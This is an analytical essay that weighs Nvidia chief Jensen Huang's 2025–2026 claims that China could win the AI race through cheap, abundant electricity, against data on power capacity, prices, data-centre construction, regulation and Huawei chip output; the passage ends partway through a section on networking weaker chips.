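# Jensen Huang's claim that China could win the AI race on energy

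## What Huang said about China, and what he said afterwards

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, the Californian company that dominates the market for AI chips. On 5 November 2025, on the sidelines of a conference in London, he told the *Financial Times* that China was going to win the AI race with the United States. He cited subsidised electricity in China, and regulation and pessimism in the West. Within hours Nvidia published a milder statement in his name, but Huang was still making the electricity argument in the summer of 2026.

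An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia calls its chips GPUs, or graphics processing units. Data centres are buildings that house large numbers of these chips, along with the power supply, cooling and cabling they need. Compute is the total calculating power available to train and run AI models, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the performance of each.

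AI data centres use a great deal of electricity. In December 2025, Huang said at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that a data-centre GPU is a two-ton machine that draws 200,000 watts and costs $3 million (transcript in CSIS, *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*, 2025). *Nvidia CEO says data centers take about 3 years to construct* (Paoli, 2025) cites Raul Martynek, head of the data-centre company DataBank, who put the needs of a smallish site at 40 megawatts. That would run at most 200 of the machines Huang described, with no power left for cooling.

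When Huang spoke, US export controls prevented Nvidia from selling its best chips in China. These rules ban the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China or require a license for it. The Chinese government also blocked these sales with its own bans, as Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Huang warns China will 'win the AI race'* (2025) noted.

### The interview

Accounts of the interview quote few of Huang's own words. The forecast, "China is going to win the AI race," is a direct quotation. Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* also quotes his complaint that rules under consideration in American states could result in "50 new regulations". Tom's Hardware's *'China is going to win the AI race'* quotes him as saying "we need more optimism", and Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backtracks after saying 'China is going to win'* quotes the word "cynicism",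 his term for what was holding Western countries back. Gizmodo's *Nvidia CEO Says China 'Will Win' the Global AI Race* quotes him as saying "Power is free." The rest is paraphrase, including everything about how the subsidies work.

The paraphrases differ on what China's energy subsidies are for. In Axios' version, Beijing wants local companies to run Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's chips, while in Free Malaysia Today's, the subsidies boost China's drive to build advanced chips. Cheap power for data centres and cheap power for chip factories are separate advantages. Tom's Hardware also lists export controls among Huang's reasons, but he doesn't mention them in any of the quotations, nor does he say there that cheap power would lead to a Chinese victory. It is uncertain how closely he linked the two in London, and his argument is better judged on the longer versions he gave later.

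Huang's statement that "power is free" cannot be literally true. Gizmodo cites an earlier *Financial Times* report that the subsidies cut data centres' energy bills by up to half, but only for centres that use Chinese chips.

Huang's complaint about regulation is the weaker part of his case. Gizmodo objected that the United States had no federal AI regulation at the time and that the Trump administration's AI plan aimed at deregulation, whereas China had introduced national AI rules in 2023 and had recently added requirements to label AI-generated content. Huang had called China "very lightly regulated" in a podcast that September. According to the transcript published by The Singju Post, he supported this by saying that China's provinces and mayors compete with one another, which has more to do with how China runs its economy than with rules for AI. His remaining worry is about the future,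 presumably that fifty states might each write their own rules and companies would have to follow them all. That worry is reasonable, but it does not show that China regulates AI less. By June 2026, Huang himself was arguing in an Associated Press interview that AI needed some government regulation and safety standards (Boak, 2026, *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*).

### The statement that followed

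Nvidia posted its clarification on X the same day. In it, Huang said, "As I have long said, China is nanoseconds behind America in AI." He added that it was "vital that America wins by racing ahead and winning developers worldwide".

Huang had been saying this for some time. On the BG2 podcast in September 2025, he listed claims about China that he considered foolish: that it could never build AI chips, that it could not manufacture, and that it was two or three years behind. "Come on," he replied to the last of these, in The Singju Post's transcript. "They're nanoseconds behind us." The remark was as much about chips and manufacturing as about AI models, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says the US needs to 'go compete'* reported it that way. In his November statement, Huang applied the phrase to "AI" as a whole.

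His other remarks that year are hard to reconcile. In April he told reporters in Washington that "China is not behind", and then almost at once that "China is right behind us" (King and Hordern, 2025, *Nvidia CEO urges Trump to change rules for AI chip exports*). At Nvidia's conference in Washington in late October, he said that America could lose the race, "but we are well ahead today", according to Axios. The London forecast came a week later. In about six weeks, Huang had put China nanoseconds behind, well behind, on course to win, and nanoseconds behind again. The technology had changed little over those weeks, but in the days before the interview the White House had said it was not interested in letting Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to China.

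Quartz described the statement as a walk-back, and in tone it was. But it does not literally contradict the interview, since a country that is slightly behind can still be the favourite to win. Huang replaced his prediction about who would win with a description of who is ahead now, and added a hope about the result. He did not mention or retract the reasons he had given for the prediction, which were electricity, state regulation and cynicism.

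### The five layers

Huang gave a fuller version four weeks later, on 3 December 2025, in the CSIS talk. John Hamre, the think tank's president, recalled Huang saying that China "was winning", though Huang had said it was *going* to win, and asked whether America was really losing. Huang joked that it had been "a very good headline" and complained that it left out "the disclaimer part, the foundation part". He never spelled out the disclaimer, but he divided AI into five layers (energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications) and judged the two countries on each.

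Huang said China had "twice as much energy as we have as a nation", and that supply was growing "straight up" there but was "kind of flat" in America. He did not say whether he meant generating capacity, which is the most power a country's plants can deliver at one moment, or electricity generation, which is the energy they produce over a period. Hamre later took him to mean capacity. Hamre also said that China halves energy costs for a chip company, and Huang guessed that American costs were "four to eight times" as high as the discounted Chinese ones. That would mean American energy cost two to four times as much as Chinese energy before the discount.

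Chips were the layer where Huang was most confident of an American lead. "We are generations ahead," he said, which is hard to reconcile with "nanoseconds". He said in the same talk that Nvidia brings out a new generation every year, so a lead of several generations should mean several years, roughly the estimate he had ridiculed in September. He might answer that the gap is closing quickly. He told CSIS that China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year, while the industry elsewhere grew by 20 to 30 percent. At those rates, an industry a tenth the size of its rivals would catch up in about five years. But these rates measure the industry's size, and a bigger industry does not necessarily make better chips.

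On infrastructure, Huang said that an American data centre takes about three years from breaking ground to a working AI supercomputer, whereas the Chinese "can build a hospital in a weekend". News reports picked up the contrast at once, but it is lopsided because he gave no figure for a Chinese data centre. Earlier in the talk he had defined the infrastructure layer as "basically software", together with land, power, buildings and finance, and had named CUDA, the software through which programmers use Nvidia's chips, as what his company was known for. Yet he compared the two countries only on speed of construction. If he had counted software or access to capital, the United States might well have come out ahead on this layer.

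Huang thought America and China each led in part of the models layer. America's frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, were "call it, six months ahead". China was "way ahead" in open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, and Huang thought this important because start-ups, universities and scientists depend on them. The following July, a Chinese open model called Kimi came close to the frontier at a much lower price and helped set off a fall in chip stocks. Huang was untroubled. In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), he argued that cheap open models bring AI to more people and so raise demand for chips.

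Huang discussed applications last. He said that if pollsters asked whether AI would do more good than harm, 80 percent of Chinese people would say more good, and in America it would be "the other way around". He cited no survey. Even if the numbers are about right, they measure attitudes to AI, which are only loosely tied to how many firms and households use it. Still, he seems to think this layer matters most, because he said "whoever applies the technology first and most wins that industrial revolution". His example was electricity, which he said was invented in Britain but applied faster and more broadly in the United States.

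This ranking puts China ahead in energy, building speed, open models and public enthusiasm, and the United States ahead in chips and the best models. Huang did not weight the layers and declined to combine them into an overall verdict, saying that the matter was "more complicated than one simple answer". Without weights, the ranking cannot support a forecast in either direction. Predicting a Chinese victory from it requires some reason to think that a lead in energy can make up for a lag in chips. At CSIS, Huang discussed energy mainly as a constraint on the United States, which would need more of it to run new chip plants, computer factories and data centres. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that plentiful power could make up for weaker chips.

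He repeated the simpler warning on 16 June 2026, when he told the Associated Press that the United States "is woefully behind in energy production" and blamed years in which the country had "suffocated" it. Boak reported his concern that without more energy America would find it harder to use its strengths in chips and models. This was more modest than his claim in London, because Huang did not say that China would win as a result.

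The charge of cynicism also persisted. In a July 2026 interview with Axios (2026), Huang complained that "science fiction" about AI was influencing policy in Washington, and warned that overreaction could slow adoption and make America lose its edge. In October he told Bloomberg that the United States had made "a mistake" over the Chinese market that was "hard to unwind" (quoted in Carbonaro, 2026, *Jensen Huang's defense of China under scrutiny after alleged spy affair*).

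### What it would mean to win

Huang's remarks shift between three ideas of victory, and the evidence that would settle one of them does not settle the others.

A country could win the AI race by having the best model, which is probably how most people picture winning. Huang's "six months ahead" refers to this measure, but he does not put much weight on it. He told CSIS that the contest is "really not about ChatGPT versus DeepSeek", referring to the best-known American chatbot and a Chinese rival.

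When Huang talks about export policy, winning usually means having the most widely used chips and software. This is the sense of "winning developers worldwide" in the November statement, and of the goal he set at the October conference, which Axios reported as 80 percent of the global AI market for the United States. Abdullahi (2025) reported in *Nvidia CEO* that he also warned at that conference against any policy that would make America "lose half of the world's developers". The reasoning is that developers who learn one company's chips and software build their products on them and then find it hard to switch. Huang's example at CSIS was Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, which built up scale in 5G mobile networks at home and then exported the technology to countries in China's Belt and Road programme. By this definition, the United States partly succeeds when a Chinese firm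 trains an excellent model on Nvidia chips.

The third idea is that whoever applies AI most widely wins. This is why Huang treats public pessimism as a strategic weakness and told the Associated Press that he would "advocate that everybody use AI". A country could win in this sense with foreign chips and second-best models.

The November statement uses two of these senses. "Nanoseconds behind" is a judgement about how advanced China's AI is, and "winning developers" is about whose technology people build on. The London forecast makes most sense under the second and third senses. Cheap electricity for data centres that run Chinese chips would draw developers to those chips and make everyday use of AI cheaper, while cynicism and a patchwork of state rules would slow adoption in America. These factors don't bear directly on who will have the best model, except that power also limits how much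 compute a country can devote to training. If "China is going to win the AI race" is taken as a prediction that Chinese models would overtake American ones, Huang had offered little support for it.

It is also unclear whether anyone can win the race Huang describes, since in April 2025 he called it "a long-term, infinite race" (CNBC, quoted by Axios).

Washington's definition of winning the AI race only partly overlaps with any of Huang's. On 3 December 2026 he testified before the Senate Banking Committee about export controls and chip smuggling. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Senators in Televised Hearing* (de Guzman, 2026) reports that shortly before the hearing he conceded that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics". The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opened by describing a race "to control machine intelligence" that was "not simply about market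 share", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Scott saw American sovereignty and dominance as at stake, and said that if advanced chips were reaching China, that door had to be "slammed shut". By his definition, a sale that Huang would consider a gain for the United States could be a gain for China instead.

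## Does China have more, cheaper and faster-built power for AI?

Huang's forecast rests on four claims about China: that it has more electricity than the United States, sells it to data centres for less, builds faster and regulates less. The evidence supports the first claim well. China's power is also cheaper, but by much less than Huang suggested. He gave no evidence on how fast China builds data centres. He was wrong that China regulates AI less, although getting permits for power plants and pipelines in the United States does cause long delays.

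### More power

Generating capacity and electricity generation are different measures. A plant with 1 GW of capacity running at full power all year would generate 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 8.76 billion kWh. A solar farm of the same capacity generates a fraction of that because of nights and clouds.

China generated 10.6 trillion kWh of electricity in 2025, roughly a third of the world's total and 2.4 times the American total (Yew and Wen, 2026, *China's electricity advantage in the AI race*). Huang's figure of "twice as much energy" slightly understated the gap.

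The gap in new capacity is wider. Nine days before the London interview, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, warned the White House science office of an "electron gap". Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote in the submission that China had added 429 GW in 2024 and the United States 51 GW, and asked for a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), published the previous month, put total American capacity at 1,251 GW, so China had added about a third of that in one year.

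Both documents put the American share of growth at 12 percent, but this cannot be a share of the world's new capacity. If 51 GW were 12 percent of the total, the total would be 425 GW, less than the 429 GW China added alone. The 12 percent is either American additions as a fraction of Chinese ones or a share of growth in electricity use. The error does not affect the comparison between China's 429 GW and America's 51 GW.

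Those figures overstate what each country gained. By China's official count, wind and solar made up more than four-fifths of its additions that year. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, explain why grid planners count only a small share of such plants' capacity. Solar farms in a region all generate at the same hours, so each new one does less than the last to cover demand after sunset. They estimate that the United States adds barely 15 GW a year of capacity that planners can count on. The same discount applies to China, so it shrinks the gap in gigawatts but probably not the ratio.

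China plans to add another 1,500 GW between 2026 and 2030, two-thirds of it renewable. That is more than all existing American generating capacity, but it averages 300 GW a year, well below the pace of 2024.

Only some of this electricity is available for AI. China has about four times as many people as the United States and generates roughly 7,500 kWh per person a year, compared with about 13,000 kWh in the United States. It also has a great deal of heavy industry. *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Ye, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that demand from Chinese factories grew by 300 TWh in 2024 alone. By comparison, estimates of the total annual electricity use of China's data centres range from 100 to 200 TWh.

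Industry therefore takes most of the new power, but AI needs little by comparison. China could double the supply to its data centres with less electricity than its factories added in 2024. Data centres use between 0.9 and 2.7 percent of the country's electricity, according to estimates Ye collected. In the United States, the share was already about 4.4 percent in 2023, according to *美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The International Energy Agency (IEA) ranks China second to the United States in data-centre consumption, with a quarter of the world total. Since the United States has less electricity than China but uses more of it for computing, a lack of power is unlikely to be what keeps China's data centres smaller.

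China loses some of its advantage because its big wind and solar farms are in the north and west, while most users and data centres are in the east. Ye reports that long-distance transmission is expensive and that provinces find it difficult to trade renewable power. Since 2022 a national programme called "east data west computing" has encouraged companies to build data centres near the western plants. This suits work that can wait, such as offline analysis and backup, and should suit training AI models, which does not need to happen close to users. Services that must respond instantly still run in the east. The west is also dry, and data centres often need a lot of water for cooling.

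### Cheaper power

The electricity discount of up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips comes from local governments, mainly in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. They introduced it after large technology companies complained about running costs, the *Financial Times* reported in early November 2025. Beijing had discouraged the companies from buying Nvidia's chips, and the Chinese replacements needed 30 to 50 percent more electricity to produce the same output as Nvidia's H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened for sale in China.

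Much of the subsidy therefore offsets the higher electricity use of Chinese chips. A data centre that uses 30 percent more electricity than it would with H20s, but buys it at half price, pays 65 percent of the full-price H20 bill (1.3 × 0.5). One that uses 50 percent more pays 75 percent. A Chinese company that runs Nvidia chips gets no discount.

The gap in industrial prices is smaller than Huang's guess of "four to eight times" the discounted Chinese cost. Large industrial users in China's cheaper western provinces pay roughly 0.4 yuan, or 5.6 US cents, per kWh. The average American industrial price in 2025 was about 9 cents, 1.6 times as much. If a Chinese data centre gets the full discount on the western price, it pays 2.8 cents, and the American price is about 3.2 times as high. For the ratio to reach eight, Chinese data centres would have to pay little more than one cent.

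Huang may have been thinking of household prices. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, shows an American price of 15 to 20 cents over the past quarter-century, adjusted for inflation. That is five to seven times 2.8 cents, which is within his range. But a data centre drawing hundreds of megawatts does not pay household prices.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI, so even a large difference in its price matters less than it seems. The machine Huang described at CSIS draws 200 kilowatts and costs $3 million. Running all year, it would use about 1.75 million kWh, which costs $158,000 at the American industrial price and $49,000 at the fully discounted Chinese price. The saving is $109,000 a year, less than 4 percent of the purchase price. Cooling would raise both bills, but the saving would still be small relative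 to the purchase price. Cheap power matters more to operators with less efficient chips, which are the operators the provinces are subsidising.

### Faster building

Huang's three-year figure for an American data centre is longer than most measurements of construction alone. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives typical build times of 12 to 18 months, citing a report by the data firm Sightline Climate. Some projects go faster. Ostrovsky notes that Elon Musk's xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days.

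Developers' schedules are a poor guide to how long construction will take. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, used satellite images to follow a site in New Jersey where the developer had promised the first 50 megawatts in four months. The shell went up remarkably fast, but the electrical and cooling equipment took far longer, and the job lasted 10 or 11 months. SemiAnalysis, which also published this study, still considers that very fast for the industry.

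Huang's figure of three years is closer to correct if it covers the whole process and not just construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues say it can take more than four years to get from buying land to delivering a data centre. Connecting to the grid is often the slowest part. Rabobank puts it at 36 to 84 months, compared with 12 to 24 for the data centre itself. New power plants also take a long time to connect, because grid operators must first study how each one will change the flow of power. The median wait rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 in 2023, according to Works in Progress.

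The hospital that China "can build in a weekend" is presumably one of the emergency hospitals built in Wuhan in early 2020, which took about ten days. It shows that the Chinese state can move labour and prefabricated parts very quickly when it wants to, but it is weak evidence about data centres, where the delays come from transformers, cooling equipment and high-voltage connections. The best argument for Huang's view is that a country that can add 429 GW in a year probably connects large users faster than America does, though this is only an inference from power plants.

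### Lighter regulation

Huang's "50 new regulations" were rules about AI. Several American states had passed such rules by the time he spoke. California had just required the developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Colorado had passed a law against discrimination by automated decision systems, then postponed it. Texas had passed a ban on a short list of harmful uses, effective January 2026. None of the three states required companies to seek approval before releasing a model.

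China comes closer to doing so. Its 2023 rules require a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. They also require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values". China therefore had the heavier regulation of AI itself, and it applied nationwide.

The Trump administration also opposed the patchwork of state AI rules that Huang feared. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on such rules. On 11 December, five weeks after the London interview, President Trump signed an executive order in which he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws his administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the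 laws stayed in force unless courts or legislators acted.

The complaint does have substance when it comes to permits for power and construction. Lehane also used the phrase "regulatory chokehold" in his submission, but about building energy capacity. His example was a transmission line in the Midwest that took 13 years.

The clearest recent case is a campus in New Mexico planned for Oracle, one of OpenAI's partners, which Knuhtsen and colleagues traced through public filings. A gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year must go through a much longer federal review, so the developers split their power supply into two plants and asked for limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides. State officials found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. After about 7,155 public comments, the state ordered a hearing, and the developers switched to cleaner fuel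 cells. The fuel cells still needed a gas pipeline, but the state land office refused it a route and federal regulators opened a full review. SemiAnalysis now expects the first power in 2029.

Mississippi, by contrast, let xAI run gas turbines as "temporary" units for up to 12 months without an air permit, and in March 2026 it approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). The data centre is a few hundred metres away, across the state line in Tennessee. Separate rules in fifty states may multiply a company's obligations under AI laws, but they let a power plant developer choose the state with the most permissive rules.

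China also has rules on how efficiently data centres use electricity and water. The government set a 2025 target for large data centres to use no more than 1.25 units of electricity in total for every unit that reaches the computers, when the national average was 1.48. Ye adds that Beijing, Ningxia and Gansu require data centres to use water more efficiently and are phasing out wasteful ones.

### Does a shortage of power limit American AI?

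Many people in the American industry agree with Huang that China has more, cheaper and faster-built power for AI. Musk has called electricity the key constraint on AI's growth, and predicts that China will "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power, partly because of its electricity. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told Congress in 2025 that the United States needed "energy in all forms". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expected American AI to need at least 50 GW by 2028. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* takes as a premise, not a finding, that electricity is the tightest limit on American compute. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, October 2026) reported a similar warning from Goldman Sachs.

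Some of these witnesses have an interest in the answer. OpenAI's submission also asked for tax credits to cover AI data centres and for looser permitting. But the engineering evidence does not depend on them. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add 21 GW of data centres in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. The country adds about 15 GW of dependable grid capacity each year, which must also serve factories and homes. They calculate that the grid's spare capacity will run out by 2027. Waits for gas turbines and for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid have grown from about 18 months to three or four years. The United States also imports many of its transformers, some from China, a Singapore professor told Yew and Wen.

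Anson Ho and three colleagues argued in a December 2025 newsletter, listed in Epoch AI's index *AI energy use*, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky makes a similar case in his July 2026 guide. He observes that American generation has barely grown for decades, but so has demand, and prices have stayed roughly flat. The slow growth is therefore weak evidence that the country cannot build. He thinks supply will "probably" keep up with data centres.

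His main reason is that companies able to afford the chips can afford the power. In SemiAnalysis, Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an on-site power plant for a 1 GW data centre costs about $5 billion, while selling access to AI models on that much compute brings in up to $100 billion a year. Huang's own revenue estimate is lower. 刘 reports that he told a conference in Berlin that each quarter's delay to a 1 GW data centre costs about $10 billion in revenue. Even on that figure, the added revenue would cover the cost of the plant if the data centre opened about six weeks sooner. Companies are acting accordingly, and SemiAnalysis counts 75 GW of binding orders for on-site generating equipment for AI, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026.

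Data centres could also use spare capacity in the existing grid, which utilities built to meet a few hours of extreme demand. Ostrovsky says the grid could accommodate 76 GW of data centres if they partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25 percent. That cut is equivalent to about 22 hours of full shutdown a year. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) cites a Duke University report with a figure of roughly 100 GW. Ostrovsky concedes that if this were easy, data centres would already be doing it.

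These remedies may only last until about 2030. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, calculates that if American AI data centres grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030 and keep growing at the same rate, they will need 500 GW by 2035, which is more electricity than the whole country now buys. Horton, who worked in the British government's energy department, concludes that AI companies must invest in energy infrastructure now. Ten years of exponential growth is a strong assumption, but flexible scheduling could not fix a shortage of that size.

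Several reports of data centre delays appeared in late 2026. In October, the *Financial Times* reported that at least 47 large American projects had been delayed, withdrawn or refused that year, according to 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*. Satellite analysis in Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* also suggested delays, though the companies denied being late. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) found that shortages of skilled labour and equipment and opposition from neighbours were threatening even well-funded projects. After the November midterm elections, the analytics firm Orennia judged that 191 GW of planned capacity faced new risk, according to Wilden (2026), in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*.

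The totals look worse than they are. 刘 cites a count of only about 70 GW of American data centres under construction in November, so most of Orennia's 191 GW must have been merely planned. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues had objected to similar claims about 2026 capacity, because trackers were counting announcements from developers with no financing, equipment or grid connection. Their own forecast for the data centres that the biggest cloud companies build for themselves had changed by about 1 percent in six months. That forecast predates the autumn's bad news, and SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to the industry, but it used satellite images of construction, which are better evidence than press releases. Power was also not the only cause of the 47 setbacks, since the same reports also cited permits and trouble raising money.

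So far, power constraints have slowed the expansion of American AI and made it more expensive, but have not stopped it. This supports the milder warning Huang gave the Associated Press much more than a prediction that China will win. The on-site plants are the main thing to watch. Holbrook and colleagues expect only about 3 GW of American data centres to be running on their own power by the end of 2026, and already see permit delays, labour shortages and a second-hand market in turbines from failed projects.

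## Can abundant electricity make up for weaker chips?

Cheap electricity can offset the higher running costs of less efficient chips, but China would also need more of these chips to match American compute, and it makes too few.

Huang made the argument in an April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Jensen Huang*. Patel had said that China, by some estimates, had a tenth as much compute as the United States because its factories cannot buy the best chipmaking machines. Huang answered that AI is "a parallel computing problem", meaning that many chips can share the work. He said China has so much electricity, and so many data centres "sitting completely empty, fully powered", that it could use "4x, 10x, as many chips". He said these could be 7-nanometre chips, an older type that Chinese factories can make. (Lower numbers mean newer processes, which fit more transistors into the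 same area.) He also asked why anyone would care about performance per watt, the amount of calculation a chip does for each unit of power, if power is free.

Huang added that chips and energy can each make up for a shortage of the other. That is true only up to a point. A country's stock of chips sets one limit on the compute it can run. Its power supply times the chips' performance per watt sets another, and the lower limit decides the total. If American companies are short of power, as Huang believes, more efficient chips help them. If China is short of chips, more power does nothing for it. A year before the interview, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, had described China as having "No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints". (This is Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster.)

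The empty data centres also suggest a shortage of chips, since they have power but no computers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) cites a rack occupancy of about 76 percent for the district in Inner Mongolia where Huawei runs a large AI data centre. Some of the empty racks may just be new, but they evidently don't lack electricity.

### The electricity bill

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, makes up for weaker chips by using more of them and more electricity. It links 384 of the company's Ascend 910C chips, while the comparable Nvidia system links 72 Blackwell chips. Each Ascend has about a third of the performance of a Blackwell, but there are five times as many, so the Huawei system does about 1.67 times as much calculation. It also draws 4.1 times as much power, so it uses about 2.5 times as much energy for the same work, the figure Dylan Patel and colleagues report. Tom's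 Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* puts it at 2.3.

A task that needs 100 MW on Nvidia chips therefore needs 250 MW on Huawei's. At the fully discounted Chinese price of 2.8 cents per kWh, against 9 cents in the United States, the Chinese electricity bill would be 78 percent of the American one (2.5 × 2.8 ÷ 9). Without the discount, it would be 56 percent higher than the American one. Huang is therefore right about running costs where local governments subsidise them.

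The penalty depends on the chip and the task. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT uses about as much energy as Nvidia's GB300 for each token (a word or part of a word) that a model processes. Nvidia's chips are improving too. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia claims that Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt.

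Chips are harder for China to supply than power. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips in CloudMatrix systems use about 23 MW, so the 250 MW task would take roughly 175,000 of them. At its 2024 pace, China adds 250 MW of generating capacity in about five hours, but Huawei needs more than two and a half months to make 175,000 chips at its 2025 pace.

The chips also cost far more than the electricity. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in July 2026 that 16,000 Huawei chips were worth about 4,000 of Nvidia's. At that ratio, replacing one B300 takes four Ascend chips, which cost $80,000, or $40,000 more than the B300. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives the B300's power draw as 1.2 kilowatts. Running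 it all year at the American industrial price costs about $950 in electricity. Even if electricity in China were free, the savings would take decades to cover the extra $40,000.

### How many chips China can make

In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the compute that Huawei and Nvidia produce. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, was arguing against President Trump's decision that month to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, but he included a case with assumptions that favoured Huawei:

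| Year | Huawei chips | Nvidia chips | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | about 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | about 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | about 2% |

Huawei's share falls even though its chip count rises fivefold, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. McGuire used the companies' published plans, which put Nvidia's best chip at about five times the performance of Huawei's in late 2025 and seventeen times by late 2027. If Huawei makes only half the assumed number of chips each year, which he thought more realistic, its share falls to 1 percent by 2027.

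Newer figures suggest that McGuire's realistic case was too low but his conclusion was right. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives 805,000 Ascends for 2025, almost exactly his high assumption. For 2026, Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million Ascends, against 5.9 million Nvidia chips. In computing power, the Ascends equal 880,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022) and the Nvidia chips 23 million, so Huawei's total is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges that most favor Huawei, it is only 6 percent.

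Export controls on chipmaking equipment explain part of the gap. China cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print circuits on silicon and are required to make the most advanced chips. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which is slower and more expensive. Blablová and Rahman reported that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips worked, compared with 90 percent at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep fitting about twice as many transistors as SMIC into the same area through 2030.

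For now, memory is the tighter limit. AI chips rely on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, but by then Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of that stockpile in 2026. It forecasts that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, of which only about 240,000 would contain Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 would use slower memory, and the rest would need stockpiled or smuggled HBM. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

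When Patel asked whether China could make enough chips, Huang pointed to Huawei's record year and said it had shipped "millions". SemiAnalysis counts 1.3 million over 2024 and 2025 combined. Many of these chips depended on Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, made abroad by TSMC. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of these dies in violation of export controls, and SemiAnalysis believes Huawei's production would have been much lower without them. Huang also said China had more chipmaking capacity than it needed, but he was talking about mainstream chips.

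Huawei's actions suggest that it has no chips to spare. It recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, citing tight component supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). At an event in September 2026, it brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

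Growth in China's chip output alone won't close the gap soon. Huang told CSIS that China's chip industry was doubling every year, and the number of Ascend chips nearly doubled in 2026 on Epoch AI's estimate. But Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's output to roughly double each year, from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. If Huawei doubled its compute output annually, it would stay at about 4 percent of Nvidia's.

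Huang's best argument was that chip shortages are quicker to fix than energy shortages. He told Patel that shortages in the chip supply chain last two or three years at most, because suppliers expand once they see demand. On that view, a country with spare power and too few chips has the easier problem. But China's suppliers, unlike Nvidia's, cannot order the best lithography machines. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to produce its own before 2030. Even on very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, it calculates that Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's in 2028.

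### Joining weaker chips together

Patel objected that older memory could leave Chinese chips with almost ten times less memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between a chip's memory and its processor. AI work often depends on this bandwidth. Huang replied that "Huawei is a networking company" and could connect enough chips to compensate.

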